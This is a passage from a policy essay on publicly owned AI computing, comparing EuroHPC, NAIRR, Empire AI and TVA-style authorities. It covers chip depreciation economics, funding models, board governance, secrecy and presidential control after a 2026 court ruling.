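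EuroHPC owns or co-owns the supercomputers, and the EU's share of the computing time reflects its share of the cost. If the EU pays for half of a machine, EuroHPC allocates half of the hours to users from across Europe, and the host country allocates the other half. This formula has helped persuade governments to pay, since each knows in advance what it will get.

In Europe, academic researchers apply for computing time through peer-reviewed calls. Start-ups and smaller companies can get free time for innovation projects, and a "Fast Lane" handles requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours within days. The US National AI Research Resource can take three months to decide on a request of that size. Europe's faster process suits companies with products to launch, but a quick check is less likely to catch a weak project.

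European applicants also have a clearer route for complaints. They can ask EuroHPC to review a decision, and they can complain of maladministration to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate EU bodies but cannot overrule them. People living near a site depend on their own country's planning and environmental laws.

The European Commission plans up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund to support them, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest. Private consortia would provide most of the investment and run the sites, so governments would be minority backers and important customers. Europe would get far more computing this way, but it would have less control over each site than it has over the AI Factories.

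### Owning shares instead of computers

American officials have also discussed exercising public control by holding shares in AI companies, which would involve no public computers. In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering taking stakes in leading AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He said the public would become "a partner with the companies". Under one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households.

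Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much larger stake of 50 percent a few days earlier. Trump said the two had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. The size of any stake was still unclear. The government has already made a similar deal in quantum computing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies about $2 billion in grants in return for shares. Its stake in GlobalFoundries will reportedly be about 1 percent.

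Government shareholdings give the public part of a company's profits, which none of the computing programmes does, but they do little for a researcher who needs computing. If the government owned 1 percent of a company that paid $10 billion a year in dividends, it would receive $100 million, but a university would still pay the company's normal price for computing. Depending on the type of shares, a 50 percent stake could give the government enough votes to choose directors and perhaps reserve capacity for public use.

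A large stake would also create a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the government would make money from companies whose safety it is supposed to regulate.

### Grant scheme, procurement deal or development authority?

The table compares the programmes as they stood in late 2026.

| | Who owns the machines | Who pays | Who allocates time | Who governs | Where to complain |
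| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR | Universities, federal laboratories and companies | Federal agencies and corporate donors | Reviewers, then a committee that includes suppliers | NSF | Apply again; neighbours go to the host |
| Genesis Mission | The Energy Department and its suppliers | Federal agencies and companies | The department and its laboratories | The White House and the department | Apply again; environmental law for neighbours |
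| CalCompute | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | An independent planning group | The legislature |
| Empire AI | The consortium | The state, members and donors | Each member, for its own researchers | A board that mainly represents members | The applicant's own university |
| AI Factories | EuroHPC, often with the host | The EU and national governments | EuroHPC and host countries | The Commission and national governments | EuroHPC, then the Ombudsman |

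The NAIRR is essentially a research grant scheme that awards computer time instead of money. The Genesis Mission combines ordinary research grants with procurement deals, in which companies supply machines and credits in return for access to public laboratories, scientists and future customers. Europe's gigafactories would also be closer to procurement than to public ownership.

EuroHPC most resembles a development authority. It has its own legal identity, owns infrastructure and spreads it across many regions, including some that private companies might have passed over. Empire AI shares several of these features on a smaller scale. Neither has customer income like the TVA's, so both depend on governments to pay for new machines when their chips become outdated.

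This dependence lets legislators stop any of these AI programmes by declining to fund it, as California has in effect done. Congress gave up that power over the TVA in 1959. The power keeps the AI programmes answerable to elected officials, but it also makes them a risky basis for a university's ten-year research plan.

Users have much less influence than legislators. Garrido-Merchán applies the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Ostrom found that where these arrangements lasted, most people affected by the rules could help change them and could settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The NAIRR's forum lets users comment on the rules but not vote on them. At Empire AI and EuroHPC, universities and governments represent users.

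Suppliers are in a stronger position than researchers, especially in the American federal programmes. NSF and the Energy Department need the suppliers' chips and cloud services, much as the TVA needed the land-grant colleges for its farm programme. There is no evidence so far that donors have steered research away from topics they dislike. But officials have more reason to keep a large donor happy than an individual researcher, because only the donor could badly disrupt a programme by withdrawing.

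## Could a public AI authority pay its own way?

Unlike today's public AI programmes, a dam authority can support itself from sales, largely because of advantages that don't depend on good management. A dam lasts for generations, and the river that drives it is free. The TVA's customers also had nowhere else to buy electricity, so investors trusted it to repay and accepted low interest on long bonds. A computing authority might also borrow at low interest, but its equipment wouldn't last as long, it would have to pay for its power, and its customers could buy computing elsewhere.

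### The yearly cost of a dam and of chips

When a borrower repays a loan in equal yearly amounts, the capital recovery formula gives the size of each payment:

annual charge = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

P is the amount borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate as a decimal, and n is the number of years the borrower takes to repay. The charge covers interest and repayment of the loan.

Suppose an authority borrows $1 billion at 4 percent. If it builds a dam and repays over 50 years, the annual charge is about $46.6 million. If it buys accelerators and repays over five years, the annual charge is about $225 million. After five years it must borrow again to replace the accelerators, while the dam's owner can sell electricity for another 45 years without a new loan.

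Low-interest credit is a public body's usual advantage over a private company, but it is worth much less for chips than for dams. At 10 percent interest, the dam's annual charge more than doubles, to about $101 million. The charge for the accelerators rises by only 17 percent, to $264 million, because most of it repays principal rather than interest.

Customers usually pay for computing by the GPU-hour. Suppose each accelerator costs $50,000 installed, including its share of the server and network. Repaying that over five years at 4 percent interest takes about $11,230 a year. If customers use the accelerator 70 percent of the time, the capital cost is $1.83 per hour of use. At 50 percent, it is $2.56. Electricity adds fairly little, about 12 cents an hour at the TVA's average price for a chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. Staff and buildings cost extra.

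The $50,000 figure is low for the newest hardware. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a system with eight Nvidia B200 chips at about $600,000, or $75,000 per chip. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Capital cost per hour at 70 percent use | At 50 percent use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000 per chip, 5 years, 4 percent | $1.83 | $2.56 |
| Chip lasts 3 years | $2.94 | $4.11 |
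| Chip lasts 8 years | $1.21 | $1.70 |
| Interest at 10 percent | $2.15 | $3.01 |
| Chip costs $75,000 | $2.75 | $3.85 |

A public operator can exceed 70 percent use. France's Jean Zay supercomputer keeps its chips busy 85 to 94 percent of the time, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). At 90 percent use, the $1.83 falls to $1.42. But Jean Zay is a research machine, and an authority that charged full cost might struggle to match that rate.

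### Rental prices in 2026

The price of renting an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. It then stopped falling, and by February 2026 on-demand H100s had sold out. Contract prices rose from $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April.

Newer chips cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $9.52 an hour for the B200 in late November. The capital cost of a $75,000 chip at 70 percent use is $2.75 an hour, so a public authority that owned B200s today could charge well below $9.52 and still cover its costs.

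That is a poor basis for a five-year loan, because traders expect prices to fall. In July, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) put the price of a GB300, another recent Nvidia chip, at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract but about $4.00 on a six-year one. The lower figure is a better guide to what an authority could earn over the life of its debt.

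Recent evidence on chip rents is mixed. *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, from the Chinese news site 钛媒体, reports that the spot price of renting Nvidia's B200 chips rose by 28 percent between May and November. But in late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic handed back rented chips and SpaceX cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by nearly 30 percent. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, adds that the price of AI output fell over the year while rents rose. Companies that rent chips to sell AI services cannot keep paying more for chips and charging less for output indefinitely, unless each chip produces much more.

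Falling rents also make equal yearly payments risky. Equal payments suit a dam, whose electricity is about as useful in year 40 as in year one. Suppose the market rent for a chip falls by a quarter every year. To recover $50,000 over five years at 70 percent use, an authority whose prices followed the market would have to charge $2.94 an hour in the first year and $0.93 in the fifth. If it charged a flat $1.83, its users could rent the same chip for less elsewhere from the third year on. Charging more at the start and repaying the debt early would be safer.

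### How long accelerators stay useful

Technology companies typically spread the cost of accelerators over five or six years in their accounts, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that investors dispute this schedule. According to Fortune (2025), the investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro replied that new software keeps making older chips more useful.

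*AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from the technology policy centre Princeton CITP, sets out the case for a shorter chip life. Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months, and each one does more work per watt. A data centre with a limited power supply may therefore do better to replace working chips with new ones. Princeton CITP thought H100 rents of $2.10 an hour in December 2025 were already little more than running costs. Rents have since recovered, which counts against the argument, though a shortage can prop up the price of old chips only while it lasts.

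Accelerators can run for more than five years. The engineer Goedecke cites Google's statement that some of its own AI chips were still in full use after eight years. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Jean Zay uses its chips heavily for five or six years and then moves them to lighter work for several more.

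Their resale value falls much sooner. Cao and colleagues found that an A100 that cost $12,000 in 2020 sold for about $1,900 in March 2026. The V100, an earlier chip, fell from $10,000 to $60 in under eight years. Cao's team also built a cluster of 128 used V100s and ran it for a year. It could serve a fairly large language model at a useful speed, but on an average power grid it would cause over 40 times as much carbon pollution per unit of output as current hardware.

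Five years is therefore a reasonable loan term, though a cautious lender might want four. After that, an authority could offer the chips cheaply to students if electricity is cheap enough to justify running them, but it shouldn't count on the income.

### Customers who can leave, and suppliers who are hard to replace

A computing authority would have to buy new chips every few years, whereas the TVA never had to buy its rivers. Cao and colleagues point out that only a few companies make advanced accelerators. One of them, Nvidia, has started to guarantee the income of some smaller cloud companies in return for a share of what they earn above the guaranteed amount. An authority that accepted such an offer would depend on Nvidia for both its hardware and its credit.

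A public AI authority's customers would have many more options than the TVA's do. If the service were slow or expensive, they could move their work to another provider, in some cases within days. This would give managers a strong reason to listen to users. But it would also make the authority's bonds riskier, because lenders could not count on customers staying.

Suppose an authority charges $1.83 an hour to cover its debt at 70 percent use, and then loses a third of its business. The debt stays the same, so it would have to charge the remaining users $2.75, and many of them would leave too. When the TVA had to pay for abandoned reactors, it could raise its rates because its customers had to stay. A computing authority's customers could leave, so it would have to default or ask the government for money.

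CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, shows how much lenders care about this. Nishball and colleagues report that it borrowed at 5.9 percent for a project whose payments Meta had guaranteed, but that investors wanted about 10 percent on bonds without such backing. By November they wanted 15 to 16 percent, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Banks that rely on Nvidia's guarantees when they lend also want a project to earn at least 1.3 times its debt payments. For the authority, that requirement would raise the $1.83 to $2.38.

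A government guarantee would lower the interest rate, but taxpayers would carry the risk. Alternatively, universities and public agencies could commit in advance. If they agreed to pay for half of the available hours at $2.56 each for five years, their payments would cover the whole capital cost. The authority could sell the other half to anyone, with no notice period, and use the income to lower the price. The universities and agencies could leave when the chips wore out, before the authority borrowed for the next generation. The TVA's local power companies, by contrast, have to give twenty years' notice.

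### A yardstick for cloud prices

The evidence that Roosevelt's yardstick brought down electricity prices is weak. A yardstick might be more useful for computing, because buyers find it hard to learn what others pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the rental price of an H100 was $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

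Private firms are already making prices easier to see. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that on 1 December the financial information company S&P Global began publishing 16 daily prices for four Nvidia chips. They cover interruptible and non-interruptible rentals, priced per GPU-hour and per million tokens of AI output. Buyers can use an index like this to see what others charge, but not how much of the price is profit. A public operator could publish what the same service costs to provide.

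Even then, a high private price would not prove that companies overcharge. The gap between a $9.52 rent and a $2.75 capital cost has to cover power, staff, buildings and the risk that the rent will fall sharply. Some of it probably reflects a shortage. A fair comparison would cover a chip's whole life, since a private owner will nearly always seem to overcharge in the first year, and a public owner may seem wasteful in the last.

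The public operator would need to be large enough to buy at commercial prices and to sell a similar service to paying customers. The NAIRR's chips are too few and too scattered for this. A single site with 10,000 B200s might be enough. The chips would cost about $750 million, or $168 million a year over five years.

Pushing prices down through competition would cost far more. One of Europe's planned gigafactories, with about 100,000 chips, would cost $7.5 billion at the same price per chip, and it would still be small compared with what the five large technology companies own. It would be cheaper to let public bodies pool their orders and build their own capacity if rents stay high, much as towns could threaten to start their own electric utilities.

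The accounts would need to include the price of the chips after discounts, which suppliers may want to keep secret, and the number of hours sold, given away and left idle. They should also include the value of every subsidy, including donated equipment, tax exemptions and cheap credit. In the earlier example, borrowing at 4 percent instead of 10 lowers the cost from $2.15 to $1.83 an hour. An authority that published only the lower figure would make private companies look 32 cents an hour less efficient than they are.

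### Three ways to pay

Appropriations are the best way to fund work that has public value but no paying customer, such as training students or checking AI systems for dangerous faults. They suit short-lived chips better than dams in one respect, because a legislature can buy a complete machine with one vote and researchers can use it for five years. The TVA needed Congress's support for much longer to finish a dam. But somebody still has to pay for electricity and staff every year, and a later legislature has to replace the machine when it becomes obsolete.

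Funding the authority through user fees and bonds makes most sense when hospitals, public agencies and companies have a steady need for computing and the budgets to pay for it. The authority can then expand without waiting for a vote on funding, and charging a price discourages people from reserving time they don't need. But the authority may favour the customers who pay most. Fees may also save taxpayers less than they appear to, because many university researchers would pay them out of government grants.

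Credits let researchers buy computing time from private providers at the government's expense. A programme can start within weeks, and users can choose the chip that suits their work. The government doesn't own anything that could become obsolete. Credits are the cheapest option for people who need computing only occasionally. If renting a chip costs $9.52 an hour, buying one for $75,000 costs less once it is in use more than about 20 percent of the time, leaving aside power and staff. If the rent fell to $3, the chip would have to be in use 64 percent of the time.

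Credits offer little protection in a shortage. After a 28 percent price rise, the same budget buys 22 percent fewer hours. In mid-2026 few of the smaller cloud companies still offered one-year rentals, and some demanded full payment in advance. Credits also send public money to the private providers that a yardstick is supposed to test.

| Method | If rental prices fall | If rental prices rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
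| Appropriations | Taxpayers own machines they could have rented for less | Researchers keep their access until the chips need replacing |
| Fees and bonds | Users may leave, and bondholders or a guarantor may lose money | More customers come to the authority |
| Credits | Each credit buys more computing | Each credit buys less, and providers may sell out |

An authority could also borrow for power and cooling equipment over a longer term than for chips. At Jean Zay, the power equipment lasts about 25 years and the cooling system about 20. If an authority borrowed $1 billion at 4 percent for such equipment and repaid it over 20 years, the annual charge would be about $74 million, a third of the charge for accelerators. If it rented space to universities and companies that bring their own chips, it would not have to guess which chips will still be useful in five years. This part of the business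 would be the most like running a dam, although it too would need long-term tenants.

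## Which rules would transfer to public compute or a national AI programme?

Secure finances could make a public computing authority harder to control, as they did with the TVA, and would not be enough to make it serve the public. The history of the development authorities suggests eight rules that could help, though each would work only under certain conditions. The rules matter only if a government has a good reason to own computers at all.

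### Own, regulate or rent?

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue that the US government should build and own data centres, train its own models and hire many more AI specialists. Their main concern is dependence on a few companies. They point to Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack, and ask whether one person should be able to undermine US policy in a war. They also argue that a government with its own AI capacity could turn down bad contracts, and that its specialists would be better at judging what contractors offer.

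The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public AI, puts more weight on access and participation. In its white paper, the group says public AI must provide essential services free or at cost, be ultimately controlled by the public, and never be open to takeover by private companies. It argues that regulation lets a society slow AI down but not steer it. It mentions several ways to give the public control, including regulators, citizens' assemblies and data cooperatives, but does not choose between them. This is a serious gap, because the TVA's ratepayers have had little control despite ninety years of public ownership.

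Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, draws on his experience of government supercomputing to respond to Sitaraman and Pascal. He rejects their hope that a sense of mission will make AI experts affordable, and he thinks it would cost the government far too much to duplicate the whole AI industry. He points out that the Energy Department and NSF have run successful computing programmes for decades by relying on contractors. He also finds it absurd to expect public bodies to be free of conflicts of interest, and the TVA's history supports him. But the TVA also shows a way to partly solve the pay problem, since it hires outside the civil service rules and has paid its chief executives millions.

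Governments could instead regulate AI companies as they regulate utilities. US law once stopped railroads from owning companies whose goods they carried, because a railroad that owned a coal mine, for example, could charge rival mines more. A similar rule could stop a cloud company from developing its own models while renting chips to rival developers. Another could require it to offer every customer the same terms. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues for this kind of regulation because a few companies dominate several stages of the AI supply chain. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* also calls for interoperability, which would let customers combine or switch services.

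Regulation would cover the private companies that own most AI computing capacity, without the government buying chips. But a university that cannot afford the market price gains little from a rule that everyone pays the same price. Lockwood adds that a utility has to stay near its customers, whereas AI companies could move to countries with looser rules.

Buying computing time from private providers is quicker than building public infrastructure. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares nine governments' programmes and calls this approach "outsourced provision". Sitaraman and Parek accept that it is fast but worry that it strengthens dominant companies and leaves officials with too little expertise to negotiate well. An Atlantic Council commission (2026) is more favourable to working with companies, and calls for a new model of public-private partnership now that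 systems such as Anthropic's Mythos are changing international security.

Credits suit occasional or uncertain demand, while regulation is better at protecting paying customers from unfair treatment. The case for public ownership is strongest where a supplier has a reason to refuse access. For example, a researcher looking for dangerous faults in a company's model should not have to rely on chips donated by that company. An authority that served only such cases could be much smaller than the public AI industry that Lockwood criticises.

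### Purpose and money

A useful law would rank the computing authority's purposes and set numerical targets for them. The TVA Act gives homes priority over industry, but a court found that it gives judges no standard for reviewing rates. A computing law could put independent safety research first, other public research and teaching second, and commercial use last. It could reserve at least 60 percent of computing hours for research and teaching. The Public AI Network recommends a public-interest mission like the BBC's, but the ranking and the numbers are an inference from the TVA's experience. They would work only if users could go to a court or an outside reviewer when the authority missed a target. AI may change too fast for a legislature to fix percentages, so the board could adjust them within limits and the legislature could review them every five years, which is about how long the chips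 last.

National taxpayers should pay for national experiments, because otherwise local users pay for the failures, as Valley ratepayers did for the TVA's cancelled reactors. Welton and colleagues' proposal for sharing such risks could also apply to computing, although they did not suggest that. Suppose a government asks an authority to buy $200 million of an unproven type of chip, and the chips turn out to be worth only $40 million. If the authority sells 50 million GPU-hours a year and recovers the $160 million loss from users over five years, each hour costs 64 cents more. If the treasury covers three-quarters of the loss, the increase is 16 cents.

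A promise to pay for failure can make managers careless, so users should still bear part of the loss. The Bonneville Power Administration checked the budgets of the nuclear plants it expected to pay for. The legislature would also have to commit its share before the purchase, since a later legislature might refuse to pay.

### The board and its plans

A computing authority's directors should work full time and have their own analysts, as Welton and colleagues propose for the TVA. The analysts would help them check how heavily the machines are used, whether a vendor's discount is real and what renting would cost instead. Harvard's Ash Center recommends recruiting technical experts across government, but assigning them to the board extends Welton and colleagues' proposal.

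Lockwood's doubts about hiring are the main objection. But the directors' analysts would mostly need to understand data centres, contracts and accounts, and people with those skills cost far less than researchers who train leading models. The rule transfers if the board can pay market salaries to perhaps a dozen such analysts. Full-time directors may also quarrel over daily management, as the TVA's first three did, so the law should let directors question the staff but leave operations to the chief executive.

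Outsiders should be able to challenge the authority's plans with their own evidence. The TVA and the Washington utilities relied on forecasts that no independent body had tested. The Northwest now has a planning council that makes its own forecasts. Before a computing authority committed more than, say, $100 million, it would publish its expected demand and the cost of renting the same capacity. Universities, companies and residents could submit rival forecasts and question the staff who prepared the official one, and the board would then have to answer in writing.

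This procedure comes from electricity planning, and it would suit computing only if it were quick. A six-month hearing could take up a third to a half of the time between Nvidia's chip generations. The authority could avoid most of the delay by holding the hearing on its overall plan for how much capacity to buy and for whom, and letting managers choose the chips afterwards.

### Getting access, and leaving

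A computing authority could reserve hours for certain users, as Congress once reserved half of Bonneville's output for public bodies and cooperatives. It could also publish who applied, how reviewers scored the applications and what each applicant received. Nobody with a stake in an application should vote on it, or on the criteria for judging it.

Sitaraman and Pascal want private cloud companies to serve all customers neutrally. Reserved shares are a deliberate exception to neutrality, so the law would have to state them openly. They are worth having only if the favoured groups can use them, and the authority should quickly release unused hours. Conflicts of interest are a harder problem, because the people who have them often know the subject best. Those people could still give advice in public while former users and foreign experts did the scoring.

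Users also need a way to leave, which most of the TVA's local power companies gave up when they signed twenty-year contracts. The Public AI Network recommends standards that let people move their data and switch models. These standards would also make it easier to change computing providers.

An authority with debts could not let every customer leave for free, but it could limit the exit fee to the income it loses. Suppose a hospital has agreed to pay $10 million a year and leaves two years early. If the authority resells the hospital's computing hours for $6 million a year, the hospital owes $8 million.

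A right to leave means little to researchers who get free computing hours and have no money to spend elsewhere. If they could exchange part of their award for credits with a private provider, they would have an alternative, and the authority would learn how many of them preferred it. Both the exit fee and the exchangeable awards are inferences, and both depend on a working private market, which may have no spare capacity in a shortage.

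### Neighbours and inspectors

Neighbours should be able to bargain together and threaten delay, as the Cree and Inuit did. An authority can give them this power more easily over a data centre than over a dam, because it can build a data centre somewhere else. It could invite several communities to offer sites, and build only where residents had approved a written agreement on payments, noise, water and backup generators.

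Sitaraman and Parek note that Empire AI's site in Buffalo helps spread AI's possible economic benefits beyond New York City. But data centres employ few people once they are running, so a host community should ask for guaranteed payments rather than rely on jobs.

A city council can agree to a site that mainly harms one neighbourhood, so the people living closest should vote separately and receive some of the money directly. Rich places may also refuse sites while poor ones accept pollution for cash, which is a good reason to apply the same pollution limits everywhere, whatever a community has agreed to. The whole rule is an inference from the history of the dams, and it transfers only when more than one site is suitable, as is usually true of computers.

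A separate body should inspect the authority for safety, to avoid the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had more success with the TVA than the EPA did because it controlled the licences. An AI inspector would need similar power to stop a dangerous system, as well as its own budget and staff.

The Public AI Network lists Britain's AI Safety Institute as an example of a public auditing service, and Sitaraman and Pascal want government scientists to test advanced models for safety. Requiring a public authority to hold a licence goes further than either proposal. The main difficulty is that the same president might oversee both the inspector and the authority, and could tell the inspector to back down. States and private groups should therefore be able to sue, as they did before the TVA agreed to install pollution controls.

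### Dividing 2 million hours

Suppose a state sets up an authority with 1,000 accelerators, which provide about 2 million usable GPU-hours a quarter. Applicants ask for 3 million. The state's universities want 1.8 million for research, the health agency wants 600,000 to forecast winter outbreaks, and a start-up wants 600,000 to develop software that would let AI models run on any company's chips. The authority's nine-member board has four members from universities, two from chip and cloud vendors, and three whom the governor chose.

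The authority needs the universities, whose presidents can persuade legislators to renew its budget, and the chip vendor, which has offered a 20 percent discount on the next machine, worth $10 million. Neither has to demand anything in return. The university members suggest publications should count for most of an applicant's score, which sounds like an ordinary test of quality. The vendors' members agree, and suggest every project should use the chip vendor's own software, to make the machines easier to maintain.

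The universities' projects now rank highest, then the health agency's, then the start-up's. The authority fills requests in that order, so the agency gets the remaining 200,000 hours and the start-up gets nothing.

This would be what Selznick called informal co-optation. Like the agricultural colleges at the TVA, the universities and vendors would come in as helpers and end up with real influence, in this case over who gets to use the machines.

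The check on conflicts of interest has to cover the allocation criteria as well as the board's discussions of members' own institutions, because the criteria have already settled the result by the time a member leaves the room. Suppose the law reserves 50 percent of 2 million hours for universities, 20 percent for public agencies and 10 percent for small companies, and outside reviewers award the rest. The universities start with 1 million hours, the agency with 400,000 and the start-up with 200,000, which leaves 400,000 for the reviewers to award. They give the agency the 200,000 it still needs, because its forecasts are urgent, and the other 200,000 to the best remaining university project.

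| Applicant | Hours requested | Under the board's criteria | With reserved shares and outside review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | 1,800,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Health agency | 600,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Start-up | 600,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

These percentages are arbitrary, and the universities could lobby legislators for a larger share. But they would have to do so openly, and agencies and companies could argue against them. Members from the vendors should also have no vote on purchases or software. If the chip vendor withdraws its discount in response, the board should tell the public that keeping the machines open to competitors' software has cost $10 million.

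### How much procedure is too much?

Several of these rules add hearings, reports or appeals. Bagley (2019) warns in *The Procedure Fetish* that such requirements can do more harm than good. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he describes the two usual arguments for them. One is that strict procedures help a suspicious public see powerful agencies as legitimate. The other is that they keep agencies accountable, because public involvement makes it harder for small, influential groups to take control.

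Bagley accepts that procedures help a little with both problems, but he thinks they work less directly than lawyers assume and may even make matters worse. In *The Procedure Fetish*, his Notice & Comment blog post about the article, he points out that Republican politicians have promoted bills full of new procedures knowing they would hamper federal agencies. He fears that many of his friends on the left are helping those politicians by defending procedure so readily.

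A process meant to prevent capture of a computing authority might help large vendors, because they can pay experts to attend every hearing and small colleges cannot. Legal review of every award would also be expensive. If an authority made 2,000 awards a year and each needed ten hours of review, the work would occupy about 11 full-time employees.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, explains why procedures accumulate. New technology forces agencies to become more sophisticated, which makes them harder for judges and legislators to understand. Legal review then focuses on an agency's procedures instead of the substance of its decisions. Procedural requirements pile up and weaken the agency without ensuring democratic control. An authority that buys chips and allocates time on them would be especially prone to this, because few judges or legislators could tell whether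 it was doing the job well.

The TVA's history shows the opposite danger. It could order 17 reactors without defending its forecasts at a hearing, and a slower decision would probably have saved its customers billions of dollars. The best response to Bagley is to use procedure selectively. A ranked purpose, taxpayers' money for national risks, analysts for the board and a right to leave all involve little procedure. Hearings are worth holding for a few large decisions, such as a new machine, a new site or a change in the reserved shares. Individual awards need only published reasons and a quick second review. Every hearing should have a deadline, after which the board can go ahead.

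### Secrecy at Oak Ridge

A national programme to build the most capable models would be harder to govern than an authority that lends out computers, because its models could be dangerous if stolen and would give great power to whoever controlled them.

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that if AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, public employees should be the first to encounter it. These employees could work in a classified facility and would feel less commercial pressure to release a model too soon. The government also has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and secrets. Lockwood replies that building such models alongside the AI companies makes no sense because it is "really expensive, even by government standards".

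The wartime work at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, shows what secrecy can achieve and the harm it can do. In 1942 the US Army chose the area to produce uranium for the atomic bomb, partly because the TVA could supply the electricity. The Army took almost 60,000 acres and removed about 3,000 people. Some had only a few weeks to leave, and some had already lost a farm to Norris Dam.

By 1945 about 75,000 people lived in the new town of Oak Ridge, and most of the workers did not know what they were making. Most members of Congress did not know the purpose of the money they voted for. Harry Truman, who as a senator had agreed not to investigate the project, got a full account only after he became president. The factories produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb in less than three years.

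Secrecy also made the work more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later described visiting the plant to check its safety. Staff were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction, because the Army had told them only what it thought their jobs required. After Feynman got permission to explain the danger, they redesigned the plant.

Neighbours of a weapons plant at Oak Ridge had to wait until 1983 for the Energy Department to disclose that the plant had lost or could not account for about two million pounds of mercury, mostly from the 1950s and early 1960s. The next year a federal judge ruled that the plant had to obey ordinary hazardous waste law.

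An AI programme would also need some secrets, but most of what neighbours and voters need to know would not help a thief. Vincent and colleagues accept that openness about some models can conflict with safety, and suggest degrees of transparency. The table is an inference about what to disclose and what to withhold.

| Information | Who could see it |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose, budget, site, electricity use and pollution | Everyone |
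| Number and type of serious accidents | Everyone, after a short delay if necessary |
| Safety test results and plans for the next large training run | Inspectors, some legislators and outside experts with security clearance |
| The trained model and working methods of attack | Staff who need them, and inspectors on site |

The outside experts could challenge plans that the public cannot see. Similarly, the US surveillance court has been able since 2015 to call on approved outside lawyers to raise privacy arguments in closed cases. But an expert panel could also make the programme look respectable without influencing it, which would be formal co-optation. To prevent this, an objection from the panel should delay the training run and be reported to the leaders of both parties in Congress.

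### Who could restrain a president?

A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 made it harder to keep such a programme independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine justices held that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. President Trump had removed two of them because, he said, their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court overruled a 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners. On the same day, it let governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection because of that institution's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack.

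The Court left the limits of executive power undefined. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), it said that an agency exercises this power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules. An authority that only lent out computers might therefore fall outside the ruling, but an inspection agency that licensed private AI systems would almost certainly be covered. The ruling does not affect state bodies such as CalCompute, or European ones.

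The majority argued that voters can hold one person responsible more easily than a committee. It quoted Alexander Hamilton, who thought a single executive could act with secrecy and speed, and that the public could more easily discover that person's misconduct. These two advantages conflict in a secret AI programme, because voters cannot discover misconduct that the programme hides. A president with sole control of the most capable models might also need far fewer willing staff than before to carry out mass surveillance or cyberattacks.

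Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders, and they call for independent oversight. But they wrote before the ruling, and Congress can no longer be confident that it can make federal overseers independent. Leaving the models to private companies would not solve the problem, because it would give the same power to executives whom voters cannot remove.

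According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate can still refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote that the president's party could not win alone. But a president might now get around a supermajority rule by dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty, so the quorum would have to be large enough to require some of those members.

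When the TVA's board lost its quorum in 2025, the chief executive kept the power stations running because customers needed electricity. A programme to build the most capable models could pause more of its work than the TVA could, because a new training run can wait. The law could bar the programme from starting a large training run or putting a new model into use while its board lacks a quorum.

The programme's funding should also differ from the TVA's. A computing service for universities needs secure funding for several years, but for the most capable models, Congress should keep the annual funding vote that it gave up for the TVA in 1959. Justice Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that taking power back from an agency may require a majority large enough to override a veto, whereas either house of Congress can refuse to fund a programme for another year. This check works only if members know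 what they are voting for, and most did not know what they were funding at Oak Ridge.

Supporters of a fast programme would object that a foreign rival could get ahead while Congress argued. An emergency exception of perhaps 30 days, with immediate notice to the leaders of both parties, would answer part of that objection. Congress would still have to accept some delay to keep control.
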